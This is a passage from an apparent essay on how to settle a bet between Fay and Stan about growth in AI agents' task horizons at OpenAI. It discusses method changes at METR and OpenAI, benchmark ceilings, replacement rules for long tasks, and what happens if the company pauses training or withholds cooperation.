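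Changes of method have already disrupted similar comparisons. OpenAI updated its methodology between its September and November reports. When METR moved to version 1.1, it could re-estimate only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because companies had withdrawn some models and others needed different software to use tools (METR, 2026). METR (2026) also found that its results became more sensitive to analytical choices as models approached the ceiling. The auditor therefore needs to keep the original tasks, instructions and reviewers' judgements, and to have the 2027 reviewers mark some of the 2026 work again so that it can correct for any difference in strictness.

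The ceiling should not be a problem in the first year, because even Fay expects agents to fail 12% of the 72-minute tasks. If her forecast also holds for a second year, the horizon will reach about 27 hours, and OpenAI's researchers may not delegate enough jobs of that length for a sample of 400. A longer bet would need a rule for replacing those tasks.

Finally, the company could withdraw its cooperation or slow down. Mother Jones notes that outside evaluators get access at the discretion of the companies they study, and Anthropic's redactions show that the most informative evidence can be withheld. OpenAI says that AI companies should have to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up their research, which makes it harder for OpenAI to object to publishing a success rate. If the company pauses training or restricts its best agents for safety reasons, as it did in the summer of 2026,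 slow growth would not show that Stan was right about the technology. Fay and Stan should agree beforehand how long a pause has to last before they call off the bet.
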